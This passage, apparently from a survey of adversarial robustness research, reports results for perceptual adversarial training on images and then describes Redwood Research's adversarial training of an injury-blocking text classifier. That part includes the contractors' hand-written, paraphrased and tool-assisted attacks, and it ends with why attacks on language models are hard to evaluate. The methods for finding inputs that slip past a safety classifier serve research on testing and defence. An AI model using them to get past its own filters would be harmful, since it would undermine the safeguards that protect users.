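| L2 | 75.3% | 12.3% | 0.5% |
| Perceptual | 72.6% | 32.5% | 2.4% |

Perceptual training protected networks against attacks missing from training much better than training with either norm did. On CIFAR-10, one version was 27.8% accurate under attack, compared with 21.4% for the "max" strategy, which trained on all the test attacks and took about four times as long. However, that version was 71.6% accurate on unmodified images, compared with 84.0% for the "max" strategy. A second version was 82.4% accurate on unmodified images, but its accuracy under attack was 21.9%, almost the same as that of the "max" strategy.

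The last column of the table is more worrying, because a thorough search of the LPIPS ball reduced the network's accuracy to 2.4% even though the network had trained on that ball. Its 32.5% accuracy therefore depends on the attacker using one of the five listed methods.

Perceptual training also assumes the attacker wants to go unnoticed. Laidlaw and colleagues acknowledge that a visible patch lies outside their perceptual ball, so they do not claim to cover unrestricted adversarial examples. When Kaufmann and colleagues tested perceptual training on their own attacks, many of which are plainly visible, it scored 26.2%, compared with 22.6% for the best norm-bounded training. Adding a penalty for variation in the network's high-level features raised perceptual training's score to 29.5%.

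*Position: Towards Resilience Against Adversarial Examples* (2024) notes that most research on unforeseen attacks still deals with imperceptible changes, and that no theory explains why training on an approximation of the attacker's options should protect against the real ones. Strengthening the kind of penalty that helped perceptual training lowers accuracy on unmodified images.

### People searching for failures in text

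All these methods begin with an existing image. In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, tried adversarial training with no required starting point and no limit on the attacker's changes. They were interested in systems for which a single failure could be catastrophic. As a harmless substitute, they used a language model that reads three sentences of a story and writes a fourth, and a classifier that blocks the new sentence if it introduces a physical injury. A failure is an injury that the classifier lets through.

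The first classifier learned from 166,210 story excerpts that paid workers had labelled. The team then attacked it in three rounds, adding new examples to the training data after each:

1. **Writing by hand:** Contractors made up stories with injuries and checked the classifier's score as they wrote. This produced 1,492 training examples.
2. **Paraphrasing:** The language model GPT-3 reworded the contractors' examples, and the team kept the versions that still fooled the classifier. This produced 12,514.
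3. **Rewriting with a tool:** The tool highlighted the words that most affected the score, and suggested plausible replacements in order of how far they would lower it. This produced 4,904.

People labelled all of these examples, including the paraphrases, because no program could reliably tell whether a sentence described an injury. Each time the team added new examples, it removed an equal number of the original excerpts to keep the comparison fair.

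The main measure was how long contractors needed to find a new failure. By hand, the average rose from 20 minutes against the first classifier to 44 against the final one. With the tool, it rose from 13 minutes to 26. The remaining failures were also less blatant and tended to imply an injury instead of stating it.

Adversarial training had no measurable effect on how many injuries the classifier missed in ordinary stories. With a very cautious threshold, the first and final classifiers each missed 2 of 2,447 injuries in a test set of about 100,000 excerpts. With so few misses, the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.01% to 0.3%. At this threshold, the classifier also blocked about a quarter of harmless excerpts. This mattered little here because the story program could write another sentence, and people liked the filtered stories about as much as unfiltered ones.

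Doubling the search time is an improvement, but it falls far short of the reliability Ziegler and colleagues wanted. At 26 minutes per failure, one contractor could still find about 18 failures in an eight-hour day. The test also used the same attack methods as training, so it does not show how well the classifier would perform against a new method. In that respect, it was less demanding than the held-out image tests, even though attackers could write anything they liked.

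### Why language models are harder to test

The story classifier had one narrow task, and the team could write down what counted as an injury. A general-purpose language model accepts any text and can answer in countless ways. In the 2025 position paper that Carlini co-wrote, Rando and colleagues argue that this makes attacks on such models hard to define and defences hard to evaluate.

Attacks on language models are hard to define because text has no equivalent of the small ball around an image within which every input keeps its label. An altered photograph of a cat still shows a cat, but people can disagree about whether a language model's answer is harmful, and their judgement may depend on who asked and why. The distance between two texts is also a poor guide to whether they mean the same thing. Adding the word "not" can reverse the meaning of a sentence, while two requests for the same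 thing may have no words in common.

Without a norm ball, a person or a program has to judge every answer. People are slow, and a program can make mistakes. If a defence changes how a model words its answers, the measured rate of successful attacks might fall only because the program no longer detects the harmful answers.

Searching for attacks on text is also less reliable. An attacker can follow the gradient on an image because pixels can change by tiny amounts, but words have to be replaced whole, so the gradient is only a rough guide to which replacement will work. Ziegler and colleagues used gradients to point people towards influential words, but left the rewriting to them. A defence that survives an automated search may therefore fail against a patient person, and a team comparing two defences has to attack each with the same amount of skilled human effort.

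Researchers can still hold out some styles of attack on a language model for testing, as Gilmer and colleagues proposed for images. The result is only as informative as the list of styles, which is much harder to draw up when the attacker can write anything.
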